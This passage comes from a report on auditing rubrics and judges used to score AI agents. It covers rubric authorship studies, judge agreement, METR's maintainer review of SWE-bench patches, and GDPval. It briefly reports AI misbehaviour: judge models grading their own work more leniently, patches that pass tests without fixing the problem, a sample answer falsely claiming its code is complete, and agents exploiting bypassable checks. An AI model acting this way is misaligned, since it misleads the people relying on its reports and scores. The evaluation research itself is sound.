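The judges agreed least on the lightest criteria, where mistakes affect the score least. This is mildly reassuring, but the differences are small. For Gemini Deep Research, the highest-scoring agent, kappa was lowest on the core criteria, even though raw agreement rose from 73.0% on the lightest criteria to 77.2% on the heaviest. Kappa fell because it discounts chance agreement, which depends on how often each judge passes a criterion.

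When the two judges disagreed, Gemini 3 Flash was usually more lenient. In 452 of 600 cases, it passed a criterion that Claude failed. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order, but only Claude's scores showed a statistically significant gap between the top two.

In another test, Rao and Callison-Burch compared a judge's verdicts with human grades for chemistry students' answers to find criteria that the judge applied badly. The judge agreed with the human graders on 81.0% of verdicts overall, but on only five of 32 answers for a criterion that gave credit for a partial explanation of ionization energy. The other criterion for partial credit had the second-lowest agreement. One likely cause is that a complete explanation also contains a partial one. When an explanation was complete, the human graders may have awarded only the criterion for a full explanation, while the judge awarded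 both. If so, adding "only if the explanation is incomplete" to the partial-credit criteria would fix the disagreement.

### What an audit can find without runs

Many faults are visible before any agent attempts the task. Others appear only in the runs, or when several judges grade the same run.

| What the auditor examines | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The rubric | Combined requirements, vague wording, duplicates, and minor criteria that together outweigh a critical one |
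| The rubric, the task and any tests | Missing requirements, requirements nobody asked for, and tests that contradict the instructions |
| An idle agent and one that looks for shortcuts | Points for doing nothing, and checks that an agent can bypass |
| Varied runs with a verdict on every criterion | Criteria that reject valid work, important differences that no criterion records, and criteria that do not separate agents |
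| Several verdicts on the same runs | Criteria that judges apply inconsistently or differently from human experts |

The get_annotation fault belongs in the second row, because anyone who compared the tests with the bug report could have seen that the function name was missing. Three engineers had reviewed every problem in 2024, but the fault remained. OpenAI later knew where to look because a strong model had failed repeatedly. Reviewers can therefore use runs to decide which criteria to reread, even when the faults are visible in the text.

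The runs must also vary in quality. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that uniformly strong attempts are nearly as uninformative as uniformly weak ones, because almost every criterion gets the same verdict on every attempt. As agents improve, a developer may need to include older models or deliberately flawed work to keep finding defects in the rubric.

An audit can also go out of date. The broken OSWorld tasks and the nine Terminal-Bench tasks that depended on material from the internet all worked when their benchmarks came out. Regularly rerunning a known correct solution to each task would catch most failures of this kind, since its failure would point to a fault in the benchmark.

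Weights are the hardest part of a rubric to audit, because an auditor cannot tell from the rubric's text or the agent's runs how many points an identity check deserves. The auditor has to ask people whom a mistake would harm, and the Snorkel study used a simulated panel in place of those people.

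## How scores change with who writes the rubric

The audit that found ten rubrics with backward weights compared a language model's priorities with those of human authors. A more direct test is to have the same judge score the same answers under each author's rubric. Most such studies compare rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models, and most use single answers rather than agent runs.

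### One set of answers, two authors

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. The team, from City University of Hong Kong, Tencent and other institutions, chose pairs that are hard to judge. In many, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.

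For each request, two annotators separately drafted yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. Most finished rubrics have four to six criteria. Judge models then chose the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric generated by the judge itself, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
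| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Replacing the model's rubric with the human one raised the seven judges' accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. Human graders showed a similar gap on 100 of the pairs, choosing the preferred answer 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics from Gemini. The graders were presumably just as capable when using Gemini's rubrics, so the criteria must have misled them.

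Writing more criteria did not help the models. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated and combined, but it reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human-written criteria.

These gains are probably larger than a developer would see on ordinary work, because the team selected pairs in which appearances are misleading. The labels also record human preferences, which gives human rubric writers an advantage. The models are no longer current, so newer ones may write better rubrics.

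*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) measured how scores change when a model writes the rubric instead of physicians. It used 300 HealthBench conversations, each with a physician's reply and a rubric written by physicians. Qwen3-14B, a small model, wrote a second rubric for each conversation, and one judge model scored the same replies under both rubrics.

| Rubric author | Average score of the replies | Rank correlation with scores under physicians' rubrics |
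|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.37 | 1 |
| Model, unaided | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| Model, shown physicians' rubrics for random conversations | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Model, shown physicians' rubrics for similar conversations | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Examples brought the average score close to the physicians', but scores for individual replies still agreed only moderately. A developer who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that the model's rubrics could replace the physicians'.

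The average is probably negative because the model gave some criteria the wrong sign. Dhole prints one of the unaided rubrics, for a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. Five of its criteria add up to 17 points and the other five to −17. But the negative criteria also describe good behaviour, such as "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", which carries −5, so a reply that met all ten would score zero. If the model often made this mistake, much of the gap comes from wrong signs rather than different medical priorities. Anyone who uses model-written rubrics can catch the error by scoring an imaginary perfect answer.

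### What the models left out

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the human criteria appeared in rubrics generated by five automatic methods. They counted a match only if two criteria would accept and reject essentially the same answers. The best method, which starts from general criteria written by people, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and the worst recovered 26.3%.

Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. The team calls these hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators did not think of it. When the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was, 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones got the lowest rating, which is for irrelevant or invented requirements.

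The models' omissions are a more serious problem. In one case, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL database query into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases". No short program can do that. The human rubric requires the answer to admit this, say which queries it supports and provide working code for those. The model's rubric doesn't require the admission and instead asks for particular software libraries and a particular code structure. Of the two answers being scored, the first falsely claims that its partial converter is complete, while the second explains the limits and covers a subset of queries. The second answer scores higher under the human rubric but lower under the model's.

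In another case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human's rubric requires asking for the rate and not calculating with a guess. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3%. The human author's position is less obviously right here, because another careful author might have given full marks to an answer that stated its assumption and invited the user to correct it. In an agent evaluation, this choice would determine whether the agent gains or loses points for stopping to ask a question.

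Even a good human-written rubric did not always control the result. One request was for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Both answers failed that requirement, and the judge chose between them by counting how many of the five criteria each met. The rubric did not mark any requirements as binding, so the judge in effect weighted them all equally. The rubric's author could have prevented this by making the binding requirements a gate.

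### When a model rewrites an expert's criteria

A model can also change a rubric after an expert has written it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, using a benchmark of 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria. Agents answer the questions by searching the web and writing long reports. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which also produced PRBench and has a commercial interest in showing that human rubric writers are hard to replace.

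Three people worked on each rubric. One drafted the question and criteria, a second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third made final changes. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, and weights of 4 or 5 mark things that an adequate answer must contain. The team did not let models draft any criteria, because it worried that reviewers would anchor on the drafts. Experts on the bankers' benchmark received criteria drafted by a model, which carries that risk.

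For this benchmark, Sharma and colleagues define "expert" unusually, as someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. These experts chose subjects they knew, but a question about history did not necessarily go to a historian.

In the experiment, a language model rewrote each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples. The team then compared judge models' verdicts with those of nine human annotators using macro F1, a measure of agreement that weights each type of verdict equally and equals 1 when all verdicts match. With yes-or-no verdicts, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The team describes the loss as 15 to 20%, but its detailed results show a fall of 15 to 22 points, roughly a quarter to a third of the original agreement. By contrast, adding a few short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to four points.

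A longer criterion can be harder to meet. Suppose an expert writes "Compares the running costs of the two heat pumps", and a model expands it to "Thoroughly compares running costs, including local electricity prices, climate and maintenance". A report that compares running costs but ignores maintenance would meet the original criterion and fail the expanded one. If the annotators graded only against the original wording, as seems likely, agreement was lower partly because the rewritten criteria had different requirements. Either way, the model had changed the content of the rubric, so a developer who uses a model to "clarify" an expert's rubric should have the expert approve the result.

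### A rubric tuned until the experts won

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and several universities, reports the largest change in scores. The researchers removed one section from a good academic paper, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. They expected the experts' original sections to be better, but judge models that compared the two versions directly preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. With a standard model-generated rubric, the model's version won every time.

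The team then tuned the instructions for writing rubrics. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, wrote the replacement sections, wrote the rubrics and judged the results. A second model, Kimi K2.6, saw the cases in which the model's section had beaten the expert's and revised the instructions to increase this quantity:

gap = average score of experts' sections − average score of the model's sections

The team tuned the instructions on eight papers and checked them on five others. On those five, the gap began at −4.2 points, became positive at the fourth revision and peaked at +2.76. The experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so most of the change came from marking the model down. (These averages differ by 2.3, so they may not come from the revision with the largest gap.)

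The early rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should cover. They rewarded what the team calls a "mini-paper", a section that restates material from the whole paper, and penalized experts for details they had deliberately left out. The tuned rubrics instead reward sections that are selective, concise and limited to their own purpose. The scores do not show that these preferences are right, though many editors would agree with them.

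The procedure kept whichever instructions gave experts the largest lead over the model, so that lead is not evidence that experts write better. The team had assumed from the start that they do. If it had assumed the opposite and tuned the instructions to favour the model, the final rubric would have favoured the model, as the first one already did.

Testing on five new papers shows that the rubric picks up a consistent difference between the experts' writing and Muse Spark's, but that difference may not be one of quality. In the team's data on fiction, for example, human authors used about six times as many semicolons as an untrained Qwen model, so a rubric that rewarded semicolons would probably favour new human stories too. The team told Kimi to avoid "superficial tells", but did not separately test whether it had.

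Li and colleagues partly checked whether the tuned rubrics measure quality. A different judge, GPT-5.6, also preferred the experts' writing under these rubrics. The experts' lead over GPT-5.6's own writing was larger for papers rated as better written (1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for weak ones). This pattern is the best evidence that the rubrics measure quality, because the tuning did not use those ratings. The team also trained a Qwen model with the rubrics as its reward. In a blind comparison on sections from their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's by 16 to 2. So the rubrics can improve a model's writing, at least to this team's taste, but the comparison included no human writing.

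Later results show how much the experts' lead depended on the model the rubrics were tuned against. After training Qwen on the first set of rubrics, the team tuned a second set to favour experts over the trained model. It then scored ten AI writers under both sets, on a scale that fixes the human sections at 10. Muse Spark's score rose from 7.5 under the first set to 11.4 under the second, and GPT-5.6's rose from 8.5 to 11.5. Eight of the ten AI writers outscored the humans under the second set. The team tuned both sets to favour human writing, but the second penalised only the faults of the trained Qwen.

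In a fairer test, readers would first rank the sections without knowing who wrote them. The team could then tune a rubric to match those rankings and try it on new papers, where the experts' sections could score lower than the others.

### Criteria that change during grading

Human authors also start with incomplete criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners write and apply criteria for a simple task, in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call this criteria drift, and it happens because people work out what their criteria are partly by grading, even though they need criteria to start.

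Two participants had a criterion that extracted names must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing how often exceptions occurred, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns out of three would fail if they graded it early but pass if they graded it late. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

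Some of this drift improves a rubric. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but it became clear when they saw the outputs that they meant different things by it. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. For a tweet containing #Nike, one person wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The software produced the same automatic check for both, which looked for the # character and matched only the second person's grades.

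The change from "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the participants lowered the standard to fit what the model usually did. If an author writes criteria while looking at one agent's work, that agent's habits may seem normal. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by hiding the answers from their annotators, but authors who never see an agent's work will miss ambiguities like the one about hashtags. A reasonable compromise is to revise the rubric using trial runs from several agents, then stop changing it and grade every run again.

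### Dietitians, teachers and the people they help

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written for the same tasks by experts, laypeople and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The laypeople were five people who had received dietary advice and five who had received tutoring. The five models were older ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and were given deliberately simple instructions. Each expert, layperson and model wrote criteria for three requests in their field, first from the request alone and again after reading three AI answers.

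The table gives the average number of criteria that each person or model wrote on some of the nutrition topics before seeing any answers.

| Topic | Dietitians | Clients | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Food suggestions | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Layout | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

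The dietitians often set exact limits. One wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. Clients asked for a clear list of ingredients, plain language and food they could afford. The models mostly restated the request in general terms, for example by asking for "clear, actionable dietary advice". A judge would probably pass almost any fluent answer on that criterion, so it would do little to distinguish between agents.

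Sometimes the rubric authors contradicted each other. One model wrote a criterion requiring the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wrote one requiring the answer to avoid the term. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. An answer that met one author's criterion would lose points under the other's, so changing the author here has the same effect as changing a weight from positive to negative.

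Seeing the answers brought the groups closer together. The dietitians at first wrote no criteria on layout or ease of understanding, but afterwards averaged 1.4 and 4.2 respectively. All three groups also began to ask for features already in the answers, such as a verdict at the start or a worked example. When an answer recommended a questionable diet, a dietitian added a criterion against it, but the models added none for errors or gaps. A model that drafts a rubric from sample outputs may therefore accept mistakes that the outputs share.

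Szymanski and colleagues did not assign weights or score the answers under each group's criteria. Their study shows that the groups wanted different things, but not how much those differences would change an agent's score.

### Bias in the judge

A model can also influence scores as the judge, even when it had no part in writing the rubric. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied whether judges favour their own work. They kept the criteria fixed and began with ones that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. Looking only at criteria that an output had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own work and that of unrelated models.

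Most judges graded their own outputs more leniently, even on these factual questions. On a set of coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. Its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so this ratio comes from a small number of mistakes.

On HealthBench, where criteria are more subjective, the reference was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than its scoring of other models would predict, and a small Gemma model scored itself nearly 11 points higher. The two Llama models, by contrast, judged their own failures more harshly than other models' failures. Criteria that deduct points were more prone to self-preference than those that award them. In the tests with checkable instructions, a vote among several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

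Changing the judge would not correct a bias in the rubric. If a model writes criteria that reward long, complete reports, every competent judge will give high scores to agents that write them. To separate the rubric's effect from the judge's, a researcher can have two models, M and N, each write a rubric and then score both models' work under both rubrics. The invented figures below show how many points higher M's work scores than N's.

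| | M judges | N judges |
|---|---|---|
| M's rubric | 8 | 6 |
| N's rubric | 2 | 0 |

Changing the rubric author moves M's lead by 6 points regardless of the judge, while changing the judge moves it by 2. Li and colleagues used Muse Spark as writer, rubric author and judge in their tuning experiment, so the original preference for its writing could have come from the rubric or the judging. They found that other judges and another rubric author also favoured models, which suggests that the preference was not only due to one model favouring its own work.

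### Two experts and one task

None of these studies scored the same agent runs under two complete, weighted rubrics written independently by different experts. This is a large gap in the evidence, because comparisons between people and models cannot show how much a score depends on which expert a developer hires.

The available material suggests that experts would often disagree about which criteria to include. In the study of teachers, one wanted an explanation of quadratic equations not to describe the discriminant, the part of the formula that shows how many solutions there are, while another wanted the explanation to include what the discriminant implies. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help when labour is slow, but deducts 10 points for advising "light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions". Two physicians may have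 disagreed, or one may have had different techniques in mind, but a judge could apply both criteria to the same sentence.

Two of the teams could learn more from data they already have. Zhang and colleagues collected two independent drafts for each request before merging them. They report how well their automatic matching of criteria agreed with people, but not how well the two drafts agreed with each other. That figure would help readers interpret the best method's 53.8%. The model would be close to human level if one annotator's draft typically contained only 60% of the other's criteria, but far behind at 90%. Szymanski and colleagues have separate lists from five dietitians, and a judge could score the same three answers under each list.

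Neither exercise would test weights, since neither set of criteria has any. To test weights, each expert would have to assign points before seeing anyone else's. Experts usually review and approve a rubric instead, which doesn't produce independent weights, even when the reviewers are as well informed as the original authors who checked the PaperBench rubrics.

### Professional preferences as the standard

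A benchmark developer could argue that it isn't a problem for scores to depend on who writes the rubric. If an agent is supposed to do a dietitian's job, dietitians should decide what good work is, and the score should reflect their preferences. On this view, the gap between rubrics written by humans and by models shows only that models are poor substitutes for the people whose approval matters.

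The reply is persuasive when the professionals know something users do not. The clients in the nutrition study wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe, before or after they saw the answers. Under their criteria alone, an agent could score well by recommending a harmful diet in clear language with a neat list of ingredients. Few clients would want that, and they would presumably accept a dietitian's correction.

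The argument is weaker when professionals are choosing for other people. Whether advice should fit a tight budget, or use terms like "glycemic index", depends on who will read it. The dietitians paid little attention to presentation until they read the answers, but a patient who can't follow accurate advice doesn't benefit from it. In such cases the user's preferences are also evidence of quality, and a rubric written only by professionals would underweight them.

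Professionals' criteria can also differ from their own practice. In Dhole's test, physicians' replies earned only 37% of the available points under rubrics written by physicians. The small model that judged the replies may have made mistakes, and rubrics tend to describe an ideal answer that few busy people would write. Still, an agent that scores 50% on such a rubric is not necessarily half as good as a doctor. The same problem appeared in the experiment on academic papers, where the model scored more than twice as high as the experts under the first rubric. That rubric awarded points for a level of completeness that the experts had deliberately avoided.

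The reply therefore justifies asking professionals, but not treating one professional's rubric as the profession's. A developer could ask five dietitians to write and weight rubrics separately, score every agent under each, and publish the range of scores. An agent that led under all five would have a strong claim to first place. If the leader depended on whose rubric was used, the developer should report a tie or say which dietitian's priorities the ranking follows.

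## Rubric scores compared with experts' own verdicts

An evaluator can also ask professionals, without a rubric, whether they would use an agent's work. The bankers answered this question when they rated models' files. Open-source software suits this kind of check because maintainers, the people in charge of a project, make such decisions every day. When a contributor proposes a change to the code, called a patch, a maintainer either merges it or asks for changes. Researchers can therefore compare a maintainer's decision with a benchmark's score for the same patch.

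### Eighteen software tasks checked by hand

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports an early comparison. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji into its parts. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests. It passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

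METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, chosen at random with at most one per task, and looked for five kinds of fault. None of the 15 could go into the project without changes.

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
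| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for the fault in the first row, the faults were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Only four submissions passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points, and small differences between the columns are not meaningful.

The reviewers in effect used a rubric with five criteria and an all-or-nothing rule, although METR calls this review holistic. Partial credit with equal weights would also have produced low scores, averaging 35% for the four submissions that passed the tests and about 17% for the other 11. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission fit to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. They were not the projects' own developers, and they describe these estimates as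 very rough.

Both projects have strict rules on documentation and testing, and many software teams would accept less. METR also did little to tune the agent. Reminding the agent to write documentation might have removed one common fault, though every submission had at least three faults.

### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which maintainers made the decisions. It used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI had described a month earlier. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed its tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

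The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks that usually run on a new patch.

METR added 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that figure as the most a good patch can expect from this review process, and adjusts the agents' results accordingly:

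adjusted merge rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68

An agent with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their patches, or 33% after adjustment.

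METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline comes from 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. They accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, which the adjustment raises to 58%. If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, the adjusted figure would be 51%. METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged is reasonable under either assumption.

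### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their main reasons for rejecting patches into three kinds: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied between models, and test results alone would not have shown most of the differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models in that area.

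METR warns against treating the study as evidence of a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. A request for changes is usually a step towards merging, so counting it as a failure penalises work that needed one more round. METR partly checked this by counting a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

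The human patches may have had an advantage, since maintainers could have recognised code already in their project. METR also assumed that every patch that failed the tests should be rejected. In a small, non-random check, it found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks. But OpenAI's audit of harder problems found many tests that could reject a correct patch. If that happened often in METR's sample, maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that METR counted as rejected, and the real gap would be smaller.

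The study offers only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but when METR kept only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. All five models are more than a year old.

### A rubric built around the merge decision

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a rubric that reflects whether a maintainer would accept a patch. More than 20 maintainers helped build the tasks for its benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, and each task took about 40 hours of work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the maintainers' rubrics cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions, and hidden tests also check the code. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that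 a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch must pass every blocker to get a weighted score.

Cognition reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, another coding benchmark. The figure is relative, so a rate of 50% on SWE-Bench Pro would mean 9.5% on FrontierCode, and 20% would mean 3.8%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported weighted scores on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks of 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. All three models have plenty of room for improvement, and their scores are too close to rank them.

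### GDPval compares agents with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extends expert verdicts to 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing. Professionals based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. A grader from the same occupation sees the request and its files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and the others by models. For each of 220 public tasks, the team collected three attempts per model and had three graders judge each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

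The usual headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties:

wins or ties = (wins + ties) / all comparisons

Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone. The choice between counting wins alone and counting wins or ties matters when readers treat 50% as the point where a model equals a professional. Suppose a model and a professional are equally good, and graders prefer each in 40% of comparisons and call the other 20% ties. The model then scores 60% on wins or ties and 40% on wins alone. Counting each tie as half a win would give 50%.

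The people who wrote the tasks also wrote detailed rubrics, which "add consistency and transparency" to the grading, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The headline score is not a sum of rubric points, so a grader can prefer one of two pieces of work that meet the same criteria. Other researchers used the rubrics more directly in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the energy that AI work consumes. Their model judge read the rubric and then chose between an agent's work and an expert's. Pairs of model judges agreed on 72.3% to 77.2% of the verdicts, but they could still differ from professionals.

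Scores have risen quickly. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. A 2026 poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan and her co-authors put the leading model at about 74%. The table shows results from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026).

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

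GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons with professionals, so it did better than them overall unless almost all the rest were ties. OpenAI left GDPval out of its results tables for GPT-6 Astra in September.

Newer models appear in a separate version by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model judge drawn from a panel of three compares two models' work on the same public tasks. The company converts the results into Elo ratings. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. The ratings compare models only with one another, not with professionals.

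### How often graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to predict the experts' preferences. They score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H and A on the same work,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Averaged over the tasks, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Both figures are modest, given that an automated grader that called every comparison a tie would score 50% plus half the share of human ties. Agreement was lower for the strong models that buyers care about than for weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's.

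Agreement with a single expert is a noisy test, so the gap between the automated grader's 65.7% and the experts' 70.8% can understate an expert's advantage. Suppose there are no ties and each expert independently matches the profession's majority opinion 82.25% of the time. Two experts would then agree on 70.8% of comparisons, because 0.8225² + 0.1775² = 0.708. To agree with a single expert 65.7% of the time, the automated grader would have to match the majority opinion about 74% of the time, so an expert's advantage would be eight points rather than five. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three experts would match the majority opinion about 92% of the time, so paying for more than one grader is well worth it.

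The GPT-5-based automated grader agreed less with experts when it judged capable OpenAI models. The team links this to evidence that models favour their own work. It still recommends grading by human experts, and it excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader could not grade them reliably.

### What a list can miss

An expert can object to a fault that nobody thought to put in the rubric. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares. Few rubric authors would write a criterion against these, but any client would notice them. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the squares by giving the model new instructions, including one to look at its own files and check the layout, and the model's win rate rose by five points.

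Experts can also consider how faults combine, as when a clear explanation makes a wrong refund more convincing. They only have to judge whether a particular piece of work is good enough, or better than another, so they don't need to decide in advance how much each fault should count relative to the others.

That freedom also lets personal taste affect the verdicts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval comparisons on plain-text work, but between 45% and 48% on PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that this model did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Appearance probably explains part of the difference between formats, but the occupations and tasks also differ, so it may not explain all of it.

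Graders may also guess which work came from a model. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. A grader who dislikes or admires AI work could act on such clues without meaning to.

Graders also vary in strictness. In METR's study, the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 43.1 for pytest. Since a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, the difference could reflect the project's standards, the agents' work on it, or that reviewer's strictness. Having a grader compare two pieces of work reduces this problem, because the grader's strictness affects both.

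However, a buyer cannot learn from a side-by-side comparison whether the winner is good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost. These experts rated about 29% of it as bad or worse, including 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. They considered 23% better than the professional's work, which reversed the original verdict. They rated the rest, nearly half, as acceptable but weaker. All these cases count equally as losses, although the few catastrophic ones might harm a client more than all the others together.

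Conversely, a model can beat poor work and still produce files that experts would not use as they are. GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of its GDPval comparisons, yet the bankers would not have sent any of its rated files without edits. The tasks differed, and GDPval's graders compared the model's work with a professional's, while the bankers judged each file against their own idea of a finished one. The bankers did not also rate colleagues' files without knowing who made them, so readers cannot tell how much of the result came from demanding reviewers.

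A developer also can't learn what to fix from a verdict alone. GDPval and METR avoid this by asking experts for their reasons, but each GDPval comparison took over an hour. Testing one model therefore takes roughly 2,000 hours of professional work, and the next model needs new verdicts. A rubric takes a lot of work to write, but a model judge can then apply it to any number of agents. Artificial Analysis combines the two approaches in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects. Model judges check facts against a rubric and compare pairs of submissions on analytical depth and presentation.

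### When the score and the verdict disagree

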